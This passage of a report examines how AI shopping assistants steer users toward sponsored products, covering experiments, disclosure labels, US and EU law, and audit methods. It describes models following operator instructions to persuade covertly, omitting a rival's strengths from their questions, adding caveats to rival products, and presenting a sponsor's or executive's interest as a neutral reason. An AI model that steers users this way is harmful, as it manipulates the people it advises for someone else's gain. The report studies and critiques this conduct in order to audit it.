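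Maier and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o suggest how much an operator's instructions might affect sponsored recommendations. With the ordinary sponsorship prompt, the model recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials. The rate fell to 26% when the model was also told to act only for the customer, and to 35% when it was told to weigh both sides equally. When told to act only for the booking site, it recommended the flight in 47% of trials, about as often as when it had no instruction about whose interests to serve.

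Maier and colleagues point out that the rate fell to zero when the user asked for a table, but only to 26% when the operator told the model to serve the customer. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the user told the model to choose on price. An operator that added the same rule to its system prompt might get the same result.

A model may also adopt the interests of whoever it reports to without identifying a problem. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) studied business advice, with a chief executive's bonus as the incentive. In one trial, projected income was $30,000 below the bonus target, and the model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000. It also reasoned that its assessment had to be objective and consider long-term value. According to the paper, models can mention the bonus openly and present reaching it as an ordinary business reason. If shopping agents behave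 the same way, asking one to explain its choice may not reveal a conflict of interest, because the agent might describe the retailer's goal as a sensible reason to buy.

### Steering through the question

As mentioned earlier, an assistant can also steer a user through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* contains an example with two pairs of headphones, both within the user's budget:

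| | Price | Comfort | Battery life | Third feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 103 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| Pair B | 114 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. One user cares most about comfort, while another cares most about the third feature, then comfort, and least about battery life. Both truthfully answer "comfort", and the software that makes the final choice then picks pair B for both. The experiment scores each pair by weighting its features by how much the user values them and subtracting a little for a higher price. Pair B is better for the first user, at 0.801 against 0.530, but worse for the second, at 0.525 against 0.760. If the maker of pair B were the sponsor, the assistant would have helped it by leaving out one question.

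In the main test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions for 40 cases, then made the final choice in a separate session without being told who the sponsor was. It chose the sponsored product 40% of the time when the question writer had a neutral instruction. The rate was the same when the researchers told the question writer that the platform benefited from one product but asked it to remain helpful. The rate rose to 70% when they explicitly told it to ask about the sponsor's strength and omit the rival's. The simulated user ended up with a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none.

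The mild instruction had no effect, whereas a suggestion was enough to sway most models in the flight test. This could be because GPT-6 Sol is newer, because the instruction also told it to remain helpful, or because it made its recommendations without seeing that instruction. The products came from one simple template, so the 30-point increase doesn't predict what would happen in a real shop.

The result would be reassuring if it held more widely, because an operator that wanted this kind of steering would have to ask for it explicitly, and such an instruction would be hard to explain if it became public. But the steering would be easy to miss. In 20 sampled conversations with the explicit instruction, a judge model found every recommendation consistent with what the user had said, including five that left the user clearly worse off. All 20 failed a separate check of whether the question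 had covered the main trade-off.

### Newer models and live assistants

The leading models in Wu and colleagues' study date from late 2025. Maier and colleagues added two Qwen models released in February and April 2026. These recommended the sponsored flight 81% and 73% of the time, the highest rates among the twelve models they tested. The drug study used versions available in February 2026, and the test of selective questions used GPT-6 Sol. None of these studies ran the full set of seven conflicts on the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered at the end of 2026.

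In Wu and colleagues' tests, larger models treated users better than smaller ones in the Claude and Gemini families, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, which Maier and colleagues suspect is why GPT-4o favoured sponsors less often in their replication than in the original study.

None of these experiments examined whether live assistants carry such instructions. It's plausible that some do, since View from the Wing notes that hotel booking sites already steer customers, and that the computer systems travel agents used to book flights once did too. OpenAI says ads don't change ChatGPT's answers, but that promise doesn't cover a travel company that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model and writes its own system prompt. Wu and colleagues therefore want to hold both the website and the company that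 made the model responsible for the assistant.

A company's written policy would not prove what instructions its model receives. Operators may have internal rules such as "do not mention higher-commission inventory first", but according to *TourMart*, outsiders can't audit these rules, and companies don't keep them matched to the version that is running. Better evidence would be the complete text that reached the model for a dated sample of real requests. That text would have to include the product data as well as the system prompt, because a field marked "partner" next to an airline's name could have the same effect as a sentence asking the model to favour it.

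A leaked prompt or a court exhibit could show that such an instruction existed, but we would need to compare answers given with and without it to tell whether it changed anything. A prompt without one wouldn't fully clear the operator, because, as Wu and colleagues note, a company could instead reward a model during training for favouring sponsors, or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Those methods are harder for a booking site that rents its model from another company, so for most such sites the prompt and the product data are the first places to look.

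## Do people notice paid steering, and does a label protect them?

People can reject an assistant's recommendation, so a model that favors its sponsor does limited damage if they recognize the sales pitch and allow for it. A "Sponsored" label is supposed to help them do so. Salvi and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments in January and February 2026 to test whether people notice paid steering and whether a label helps. The 2,012 participants were Americans who regularly read e-books.

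### Five ways to offer a book

Each participant browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle books, priced between $2.99 and $10, and chose one to receive afterwards. The software had randomly chosen a fifth of the books they saw to be sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The other four groups talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3 235b. Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back five books and showed the sponsored one first.

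In the first chat group, the chatbot described every book neutrally, using the catalogue's own text. In the second, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. The third group got the same persuasion, but they were warned beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products had a "Sponsored" label next to it. In the fourth, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

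| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

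People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When a model tried to persuade them, they picked one roughly three times as often, and the rate did not differ significantly among the five models. One of the five was Claude Opus 4.5, which had mostly declined to recommend the sponsored flight to Mumbai. It may have complied here because the instruction to persuade was more explicit and the sponsored books, unlike the flight, did not cost twice as much as the alternatives.

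The models rarely lied. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, tied it to the reader's tastes, and added caveats to its rivals. Conversations with more caveats about the rivals were more likely to end with a sponsored choice, though this is only a correlation because the researchers didn't control which tactics the models used. The results still suggest that checking for false statements would miss most of the steering. An assistant selling headphones could steer a buyer the same way by mentioning that a rival pair "may feel tight after an hour" and leaving out that the sponsored pair does too.

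### When an integration only changes the order

Many integrations contain no instruction to persuade. A shopping tool or merchant feed may just put a partner's product first, as in the first chat group. Its sponsored books did only 4.4 percentage points better than those on the search page, a difference that could be due to chance. Persuasion added another 34 points. If people see all the options with neutral descriptions, reordering probably influences them far less than a model that argues for one of them.

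The effect of reordering may still be large enough to make placement worth selling. The 26.8% in the first chat group was reliably above the 20% expected by chance, a difference that would mean a third more sales for a seller. The published standard errors are also consistent with chat placement beating search placement by as much as 10 points.

The result doesn't cover an assistant that reads a reordered list and recommends a single product. The order then influences the model before the user sees anything, and position strongly affected some of the shopping agents discussed earlier. A model might also describe the first product more favourably because it treats the order as a sign of quality. This experiment couldn't have shown that, because the chatbot in the placement group kept to the catalogue's descriptions.

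### Who noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which products the system had favoured. Detection accuracy is the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

Most people scored zero because they noticed nothing. With open persuasion, only 22.3% reported bias, but about 80% of the products those people named were sponsored. With hidden persuasion, 14.6% reported bias. Hiding the intent roughly halved both detection accuracy and the gain in sponsored choices over chance, so an operator that wanted to avoid suspicion would have to give up much of its influence.

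The 35.1% in the labelled group is surprisingly low, since the labels had already identified the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. Some may also have thought an openly labelled promotion was fair and so reported no bias, which would give them a score of zero. The figure probably understates how many people read the labels.

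### How much the label helped

The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The labels may still have helped, since the standard errors are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 12 points to an increase of 1. But even a 12-point reduction would have left nearly half of the participants choosing a sponsored book. The labelled group also took part two weeks after the unlabelled one, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

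The label did not change the model's arguments. Some models even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A label might work better when a product is only listed first, because it would not have to counteract an argument, but the study did not test this.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a similar result for flattery. The 2026 study of 2,610 people compared three warnings with no warning. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI did not significantly change how they saw it. Warnings that the AI was sycophantic slightly lowered their trust in it and their willingness to use it again but, as the title indicates, did not reduce its influence on them.

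In the flight experiment, by contrast, a short request from the user to ignore sponsored airlines removed most of the sponsored recommendations. A label leaves the sales pitch unchanged, so readers have to discount it themselves.

### Whether readers ended up worse off

To find out how much people valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead of the book. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book changed little in the search group but fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

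The first result is some evidence against serious harm. If the chatbot had pushed people into books they didn't want, more of them should have taken the dollar. But the offer measures only whether a book is worth more than $1 to the reader, not whether she would have preferred another one. Suppose a reader values the sponsored novel at $3 and the one she would otherwise have chosen at $5. She turns down the dollar either way, so the test shows no harm, even though the steering left her with a book worth $2 less to her. With about 400 people in each group, the test could also easily have missed a 5-point difference.

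The changes of mind after debriefing are just as hard to interpret. Some people may have realized they had chosen the wrong book, while others may have taken the dollar because they resented the manipulation. The drop was just as large in the group that had seen labels throughout, so those people must have learned something from the debriefing that was not in the labels.

The design also left out several ways that steering can cost people money. Participants did not pay for their books, and the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. A real sponsor might be the company with the highest profit margin, and a wrong choice of headphones costs more than a wrong choice of novel. Participants believed they would receive the book they chose, but after collecting the data the researchers ran into logistical problems and paid them the price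 of the book instead.

An operator that relies on satisfaction surveys to check whether advertising harms its users could miss this kind of steering. People in all the chat groups, including those the model was steering, rated the experience higher than people in the search group did, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

In a better test, researchers would ask people what they need before showing them any recommendation, then check how well the purchase meets those needs and what it cost. A few weeks later, they could offer to swap the product for the best unsponsored alternative. If people who had received sponsored advice accepted the swap more often than the others, the steering would have led them to something they liked less.

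### Ads woven into chatbot replies

In an older University of Michigan study, *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked ads for relevant products into the text of its replies. They told 179 participants that the task was to assess its personality. Some participants received no ads, some received unlabelled ads, and some received ads with a "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner of the reply. The chatbot used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, both long since superseded.

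In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realized that these were ads. About half of the participants shown the "Sponsored" link said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it. More people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop showing them. An assistant that answered such questions truthfully might therefore inform more people than a link in the corner.

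Participants rated replies with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than replies without ads. They found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive when the ads were labelled. Each combination of model and condition had only about 30 people, so the exact ratings are unreliable. The ads also appeared in every reply where they were remotely relevant, which should have made them easier to spot than occasional ads.

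Tang and Shin (2026) write in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads into its responses* that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions, but the study did not record purchases. Self-reports can err in either direction, since people may not recognize an influence or may overstate it when asked.

An operator has a reason to make an ad label small if the label makes its assistant look worse. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an ad reduced trust in the AI even when users had explicitly asked for the product. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for where to place ads in AI answers, also raises the concern that labeling an ad inside an answer may make it read less smoothly and feel intrusive.

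### What people say they would accept

Many people would knowingly accept biased advice if it were free. TechRound reports a survey by PSE Consulting of 4,250 adults in the UK, the US, France and Germany who use AI when shopping online. 43% preferred a free assistant whose recommendations were influenced by advertising, while 27% would pay for a fully impartial one. Americans were the most willing to pay, at 34%.

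The same survey found that 40% would trust AI recommendations less if advertising were involved, including half of those aged 55 and over and about a third of those under 35. The two answers are compatible, because someone can trust an assistant a little less and still find it useful. According to Ji and colleagues, 27% of 1,000 American assistant users told the research firm Zappi that ads would make them less willing to use personalization. An assistant that knows less about its users may give them worse advice even if no advertiser influences it.

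These surveys support the operators' argument that ads pay for access. They don't show that people accept hidden incentives, because the PSE question stated that advertising influenced the free assistant. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports a survey of only 48 people in which more than a third of the comments raised trust and objectivity. Someone who accepts some influence in exchange for a free service may expect a slightly worse choice of headphones without expecting to be steered toward a payday loan.

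### What US law requires

The main US rule is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to comments by the advocacy group Free Press (2026), the FTC must show a material misrepresentation or omission that was likely to mislead customers acting reasonably. It does not have to show that any particular customer was fooled. An assistant that calls a flight the best choice and conceals that the airline pays for recommendations could plausibly count as deceptive under this test.

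Information is "material" if, roughly, it would affect people's decisions. A company could therefore argue from the weak effect of labels in the book experiment that disclosure would have changed nothing. That argument is somewhat persuasive, but the experiment couldn't rule out a moderate effect, and some people changed their minds once they had a full explanation.

The FTC has long applied the same principle to rankings ordered by payment, as in its 2013 letter to search companies. In 2020 it settled with LendEDU, a loan-comparison site it had accused of selling places in rankings the site called objective. A company that sold places in its assistant's recommendations while calling them impartial would be in much the same position.

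Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, people who recommend a product should disclose any connection with the seller, such as an affiliate commission, that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much weight they give the recommendation. Owens and Law argue that endorsement rules and laws against unfair practices already give enforcers several tools to use against AI agents.

These rules don't fit an inherited interest well. Suppose an assistant summarizes a commission-funded review of headphones and leaves out the publisher's notice. The publisher has told its own readers, and the assistant's operator has no connection with the shop, so both may have complied with the guides even though the user doesn't know about the commission. The operator would be at greater legal risk if it advertised its recommendations as free of all commercial influence. A narrower promise, such as OpenAI's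 that ads don't influence answers, would still be true in this case.

### The European rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that don't clearly disclose paid advertising or payments made specifically to rank higher. Indirect payments count too, so a shopping service would have to disclose that it moved a headphone maker up its list in return for a higher commission on each sale. It is less clear whether a written answer that names one pair of headphones counts as a search result.

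The directive also requires marketplaces and comparison services to explain the main factors behind their rankings, and it prohibits companies from hiding the commercial purpose of what they publish. A review site that concealed its commissions could break the second rule. The directive would be harder to apply to an assistant that repeated the review, because the shop paid the publisher for sales and didn't pay anyone to rank higher in the assistant's answer.

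Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must label each ad and identify who paid for it. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and makes it available to the public, which fits a marketplace better than a private chat. Its definition of an ad also requires payment for promoting the information. An ad sold by a platform meets that definition, but a recommendation drawn from someone else's commission-earning review generally would not.

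### Proposals in 2026

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses AI companies that secretly steer their models' answers. The proposal was open for comment until the end of that month. The FTC's announcement concerns ideological objectives, not sponsors, but the law firm ZwillGen, in *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), reads the draft as covering any undisclosed objective other than accuracy, which would include earning a commission.

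Even on that reading, the statement would probably not cover inherited commissions. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that the statement targets deliberate decisions to put another objective ahead of accuracy, and excludes errors caused by a model's technical limits. An assistant that repeats a biased review without detecting the bias looks more like a technical error than a deliberate decision. The firm also notes that the statement would not be a rule and would create no new legal obligations.

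The proposed disclosure standard would require more than a notice in the terms of service. The more a system departs from what users expect, the more visible and persistent the notice would have to be. Another law firm, Reed Smith (2026), adds that companies would have to repeat the notice. The warning and labels in the book experiment came fairly close to this standard, yet more than half of the participants still chose a sponsored book, so an operator could follow the standard and keep most of its influence.

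In joint comments, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that the statement would make the government a judge of truth and violate the First Amendment. They accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injury. A case about undisclosed payment would fit that description better than one about ideology, because the FTC could prove the payment without deciding which headphones are best.

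There are few enforcement cases to draw on. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE* (2026), all but one of the statement's examples are hypothetical, and the one real case concerned a company's claims about what its AI tool could do.

New chatbot bills mostly address problems other than paid steering. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in the US states. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies their common themes as telling people they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and preventing false claims about professional licences. A Pennsylvania bill described by MediaPost (2026) covers AI-made material that misleads people about advertised goods, but not payments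 for an assistant's advice.

Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, a federal bill, would ban chatbot advertising to minors, according to Ji and colleagues. The ban would protect teenagers from sponsored recommendations, but probably not from commission-funded reviews that a chatbot summarizes. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on a bipartisan federal bill that would have the FTC enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. This bill would help with commissions that influence an assistant's sources only if companies had to disclose the interests behind those sources.

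Without a new law, operators could disclose some of those interests by scanning cited pages for affiliate notices, as GetCited did, and adding "earns commission" beside the link. The scan would have the same gaps as GetCited's, and users would learn only that the publisher had an interest, not whether it had changed the recommendation.

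## Can outsiders detect the influence?

A user who asks for headphones under $150 sees the answer, its links and any labels. She can open the links and look for affiliate notices, but she can't see the operator's system prompt or contracts, or the pages the assistant read but didn't cite. Asking the assistant may not help. A writer for the trade site AdExchanger asked ChatGPT about the location of ads, and OpenAI said its answer was wrong.

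Researchers can see more through an API, which may return the pages behind an answer, though how much it returns depends on the operator. Of the three assistants in Monaco and colleagues' study of popular brands, only OpenAI's model came with an ordered record of its searches. The API may also lack the system prompt that ordinary users get.

A seller knows what it paid and what it wrote in its merchant feed, but OpenAI gives ChatGPT's advertisers only totals, such as counts of views and clicks. They can't see which conversations triggered their ads, according to Search Engine Land. Advertisers therefore can't tell from their own records whether the answers above their ads favoured them.

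Courts and regulators can demand internal documents, though they have to know what to ask for. Other officials can only request them. After OpenAI announced its ads, Senator Markey wrote to the company for more details on how it would protect users from manipulation.

The operator has the system prompts, feeds, contracts and logs. Outsiders get much of what they know about its commercial ties from what it chooses to publish, and Qiu and Mei's survey of advertising in the main assistants covers only officially documented arrangements. Even the operator may not know which of the pages its assistant reads earn commissions.

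### Recording who had an interest in a claim

An answer can cite an affiliate review accurately and still mislead by leaving out the commission. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose a record for catching such omissions. For each combination of question, source and answer, an auditor makes four judgments:

- I: the source has an interest that is relevant to the question
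- A: the answer adopts the source's claim
- M: the interest is material, meaning that it affects how a reader should interpret the claim
- D: the answer adequately discloses the interest

Each judgment is 1 for yes, 0 for no, or unknown. The result is

R = I × A × M × (1 − D)

so R is 1 only if the answer adopted a claim from an interested source and left out an interest that mattered. If any of the four is unknown, so is R. The table applies the rule to an affiliate review of headphones.

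| Case | I | A | M | D | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer repeats the review's top pick and doesn't mention the commission | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The answer repeats the pick and mentions the commission | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer takes only the headphones' weight from the review | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The assistant read the review but did not adopt its pick | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
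| The auditor can't tell whether the review earns a commission | unknown | 1 | 1 | 0 | unknown |

The last row shows the method's biggest improvement over scanning cited pages for affiliate notices, because a scan would count that review as having no disclosed interest. Zhou and colleagues also require evidence that others can check, such as a sponsorship notice saved with the version of the page the assistant used. A gushing tone or a high search ranking may justify a closer look but doesn't establish an interest.

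Four judgments with three possible values each make 81 combinations. Under the rule, one is an omission, 15 are not, and 65 are unknown. A looser rule would clear an answer as soon as one judgment ruled out an omission, for example because the assistant had ignored the review, and would settle 66 of the 81. This seems good enough for estimating how often assistants leave out interests, since there is an established reason for clearing each answer, though a complete record would be more useful in a formal complaint.

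Zhou and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic records. Their software gave the expected result for all 81 combinations and rejected 192 records that they deliberately damaged, so it applies its rule correctly. They have not yet tested whether two people would agree that a particular commission is material, or how often either would find it.

Even a correct R of 1 shows only that the answer omitted something. The model might have named the same headphones from memory, without any review. The fourth row of the table also requires a list of everything the assistant read, which users of the ordinary ChatGPT website don't get.

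Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, move the check to the moment before the assistant writes. They give each retrieved page a score:

score = (incentive × advocacy × opacity × apparent independence)^¼

A reviewer rates each factor from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Opacity is high when the page discloses its interest poorly. An affiliate review with ratings of 0.75, 0.75, 0.5 and 1 would score 0.73. A headphone maker's own product page might get 0 for apparent independence, which makes the score 0 however strongly the page promotes the product. The score therefore flags interests that a reader could miss. Depending on the score, the assistant would use the page as usual, use it with a note about the interest, leave it out, or set it aside for review.

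In a pilot, two reviewers divided up 200 real pages, ten for each of 20 questions, and could score 186 of them. Among pages about product recommendations, 55% scored at least 0.5, compared with 20% for health, finance and local services. These percentages are rough because each subject had only five questions and each page had only one reviewer.

Leaving out every page that scored 0.5 or more would have removed 38% of the evidence, weighted by search position. That is a heavy loss, since an affiliate reviewer may have measured something nobody else has. Keeping those pages and adding a note about the commission would preserve the measurements, but Zhou and Qian did not generate any answers, so it is unknown whether such notes would reach the user or help. Outsiders could use the same score to decide which answers to examine first.

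Tool replies need a different kind of record because outsiders can learn little from them. Pouryousef and colleagues found that 65% of the ad links in tool replies hid their destination, and that EasyList, a standard list for blocking web ads, recognized only 4.5% of the ads. They propose that each paid item carry a machine-readable note listing the advertiser, the reason the item was selected, the commercial relationship and the link's destination. The assistant's software would show the note to the user regardless of what the model wrote.

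Such notes would depend on tool providers' honesty, though auditors could compare them with the affiliate codes in the links. Pouryousef and colleagues also suggest feeding saved tool replies to assistants and counting how often a "sponsored" label still appears in the answer. Researchers could do that now, without an operator's permission.

### Putting a price on a seller's cue

Provenance records can reveal that a seller had an interest, but not how strongly the seller's wording affected the choice. The usual measure is how often a model picks a product with a seller cue over an identical one without it. This measure can't separate a strong cue from a very strong one when the model picks the product with the cue almost every time.

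*A Cue's Hidden Price* solves this by making the product with the cue more expensive. The researchers, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and added a sentence to one of them. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26%, until the model chose it only half the time. The cue's price-equivalent is

PE = the smallest g for which S(g) ≤ ½

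where g is the price premium and S(g) is the share of trials in which the model still picks the product with the cue. Suppose two pairs of headphones cost $100, and the model picks the one with the cue 70% of the time at $112 and 40% of the time at $118. On a straight line between those points, the share reaches 50% at $116, so the cue is worth 16% of the price. The researchers balanced which product came first and which carried the cue, so that neither could explain the result.

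One study ran 113,472 trials on seven models, using headphones and coffee machines as the products. In the headphone trials, GPT-4o chose the product with added text at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, for each of six kinds of text. The effect of each kind was equivalent to a price difference of between 1.6% and 21.4%. On a $130 pair of headphones, "Only a few left in stock" was worth about $2, and a claim to be the best-selling model with over 100,000 customers was worth about $28.

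Choice rates can even rank cues in the wrong order. At equal prices, GPT-4o preferred "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" to "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" in 72% of trials, compared with 95% for the low-stock notice. But it still preferred the first wording at prices up to 22.3% higher. Both sentences state the same fact, so a buyer would be paying for the wording alone. A best-seller claim is harder to judge, because popularity may be a fair reason to pay a little more.

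A high price-equivalent can also mean that the model gives little weight to price. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when it cost 10% more. Auditors therefore need a comparison without any cue. In those trials, first place in the list was worth at most 3.2% of the price with the price-sensitive models, 14% with GPT-4o mini and over 80% with Nova Micro. If a shop sold first place, the cost to the user could vary widely depending on which model did the shopping.

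The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Each category had only six product pairs, and the estimate for one best-seller claim ranged from 10% to more than 26% across pairs. Rewording the request changed the values for strong cues by up to about 8 points. GPT-4o is also old, so the dollar figures shouldn't be applied to current assistants.

This method measures the effect a cue could have, but it can't detect whether anyone paid for it. To apply it to a commercial deal, an auditor could label one product as coming from a partner and measure how far its price could rise before the assistant switched to the rival. The result would be in dollars, which would mean more to a regulator than a change in odds. Outsiders can run this test in a mock shop, but they can't change the prices that ChatGPT receives from real merchants. An operator could run it with its own system prompt and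 product data.

### Changing one thing on a live assistant

An auditor can test a live assistant by asking it the same questions from two accounts that differ in one respect. One such test is fairly easy to run on ChatGPT, because OpenAI lets free-plan users turn ads off. If ads influence the answers directly, accounts with ads should get different recommendations from accounts without them.

Free and paid accounts may differ in more than ads. In *AI conversation audit*, Scherr (2026) examined how response quality changes between free and paid versions. To test a partnership for influence, an auditor can compare the partner's share of recommendations in assistants with and without the deal, as in the earlier example of a brand whose share rose from 40% to 42%.

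The number of answers needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that recommend the product. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

| Shares to tell apart | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | about 350 |
| 30% and 35% | about 1,370 |
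| 30% and 32% | about 8,400 |
| 30% and 31% | about 33,300 |

A test with 200 answers in each group could easily miss a 5-point effect, so a finding of "no difference" means little without the sample size. The formula also treats the answers as independent. If an auditor asks one question 1,370 times, the result applies only to that question. For conclusions about shopping advice in general, it is better to ask many questions a few times each. Monaco and colleagues asked each of their questions ten times and calculated their margins of error from the variation between questions.

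Testing many companies also produces false positives. If an auditor checks 50 advertisers and none of them influences the answers, two or three will still seem to by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The auditor should either name the companies in advance or correct for the number of tests.

Operators also change their models, sometimes without announcing it, so Seer Interactive's before-and-after comparison of citations couldn't isolate the effect of advertising. Running both accounts at the same time largely avoids this problem, as long as the operator gives them the same version of the model.

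Personalization is harder to control for. OpenAI matches ads to the topic, the user's past chats and past responses to ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a custom language model uses several turns of conversation to interpret what the user wants. An auditor therefore has to give both test accounts the same history and script whole conversations.

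A third account identical to one of the first two shows how much answers vary even when accounts match. Pouryousef and colleagues cite a 2013 study of Google that used such a duplicate account and found personalization in 11.7% of search results. Axios reports that users can clear their ad data and that OpenAI says doing so "won't affect your chats", another promise that matched accounts could test.

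Web search also adds variation, because two accounts may get different pages for the same question, or one may search when the other doesn't. Auditors should save the pages and record whether a search took place. But they shouldn't discard pairs of answers just because the pages differ, since a deal might work by changing which pages the search returns.

Auditors should also keep the full text of every answer. Maier and colleagues warn that small choices in a study's setup can cause large differences in its results, and others can check those choices only if they have the answers.

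Simulated accounts also have limits. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) notes that outside audits struggle to build representative samples. Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake so that the platform treats them normally. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) discusses the legal difficulties this can cause.

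A researcher who buys ads can run a stronger test, because she controls the payment. Deda reports that SE Ranking ran its own ChatGPT ads for about two weeks and got more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks. SE Ranking could have switched the campaign on and off on randomly chosen days and asked ChatGPT the same product questions throughout. If ChatGPT named the company more often on days with ads, the ads would be the likely reason. Researchers have already posed as an advertiser on Facebook and run real job ads to look for discrimination in who saw them.

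Small brands suit this test. If ChatGPT normally names a brand in 1% of relevant answers, detecting a rise to 3% takes about 770 answers in each group. The test would need many switches because ChatGPT's answers may change from day to day for other reasons. It would also miss any effect that lasts beyond the day of the ad, and a small advertiser's results wouldn't show how OpenAI treats its largest customers.

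### 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaé Metaxa (August 2026), is the largest academic study of ChatGPT's ads so far. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa described the work for a general audience that October in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Brookings Institution, 2026). According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts representing people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial or ethnic makeup. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

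Accounts from lower-income neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of seeing one fell by 2% for every additional $1,000 of median household income. At that rate, if an account from a $50,000 neighbourhood saw ads in 4% of its conversations, one from a $100,000 neighbourhood would see them in about 1.5%.

The researchers don't know why, and the pattern doesn't show that OpenAI targets poorer people. Advertisers may have targeted certain audiences, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. The study found no statistically significant link with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

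The study also found that the ads were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text and mostly promoted a company rather than a particular product. This independently supports the part of OpenAI's promise that is visible on screen. It doesn't show whether advertising changed the answers, because an assistant could keep every ad in a separate box and still favour the advertiser in its text.

The same data might allow a first check, if the researchers kept the answers. The average prompt appeared about 380 times, presumably with an ad in some conversations and without one in others. They could test whether ChatGPT named an advertiser more often when that advertiser's ad was shown. Even if it did, the mention might have caused the ad, since the ad system reads the conversation.

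SE Ranking's survey of 50,006 prompts has a similar limit. Search Engine Land reports that ChatGPT cited the advertiser in 3.63% of the answers that appeared above ads, and the exact page in the ad in only 0.09%. Ads and answers therefore seem to draw on largely different pages. This is some evidence that buying an ad does not automatically earn a citation, but it does not rule out a smaller effect.

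The number of ads people see also depends on what they ask and when. The academic study found about three ads per hundred conversations. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* describes a test of more than 401,000 prompts in May and June. SE Ranking found ads on about a quarter of commercial prompts in July. Comparing counts from different studies therefore isn't enough to show whether ads are becoming more common.

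### What operators would have to release

The sample sizes in the table are tiny for an operator like OpenAI, which could collect 33,300 shopping answers in each group very quickly. To make its promise about ads testable, OpenAI could switch off ads for a random set of users without changing their plan or message limits, and let an independent auditor compare the two groups' recommendations. It could test partnerships by hiding partner status for a random share of requests, as suggested earlier for tools. It would have to agree in advance to publish the results, including any that embarrassed it.

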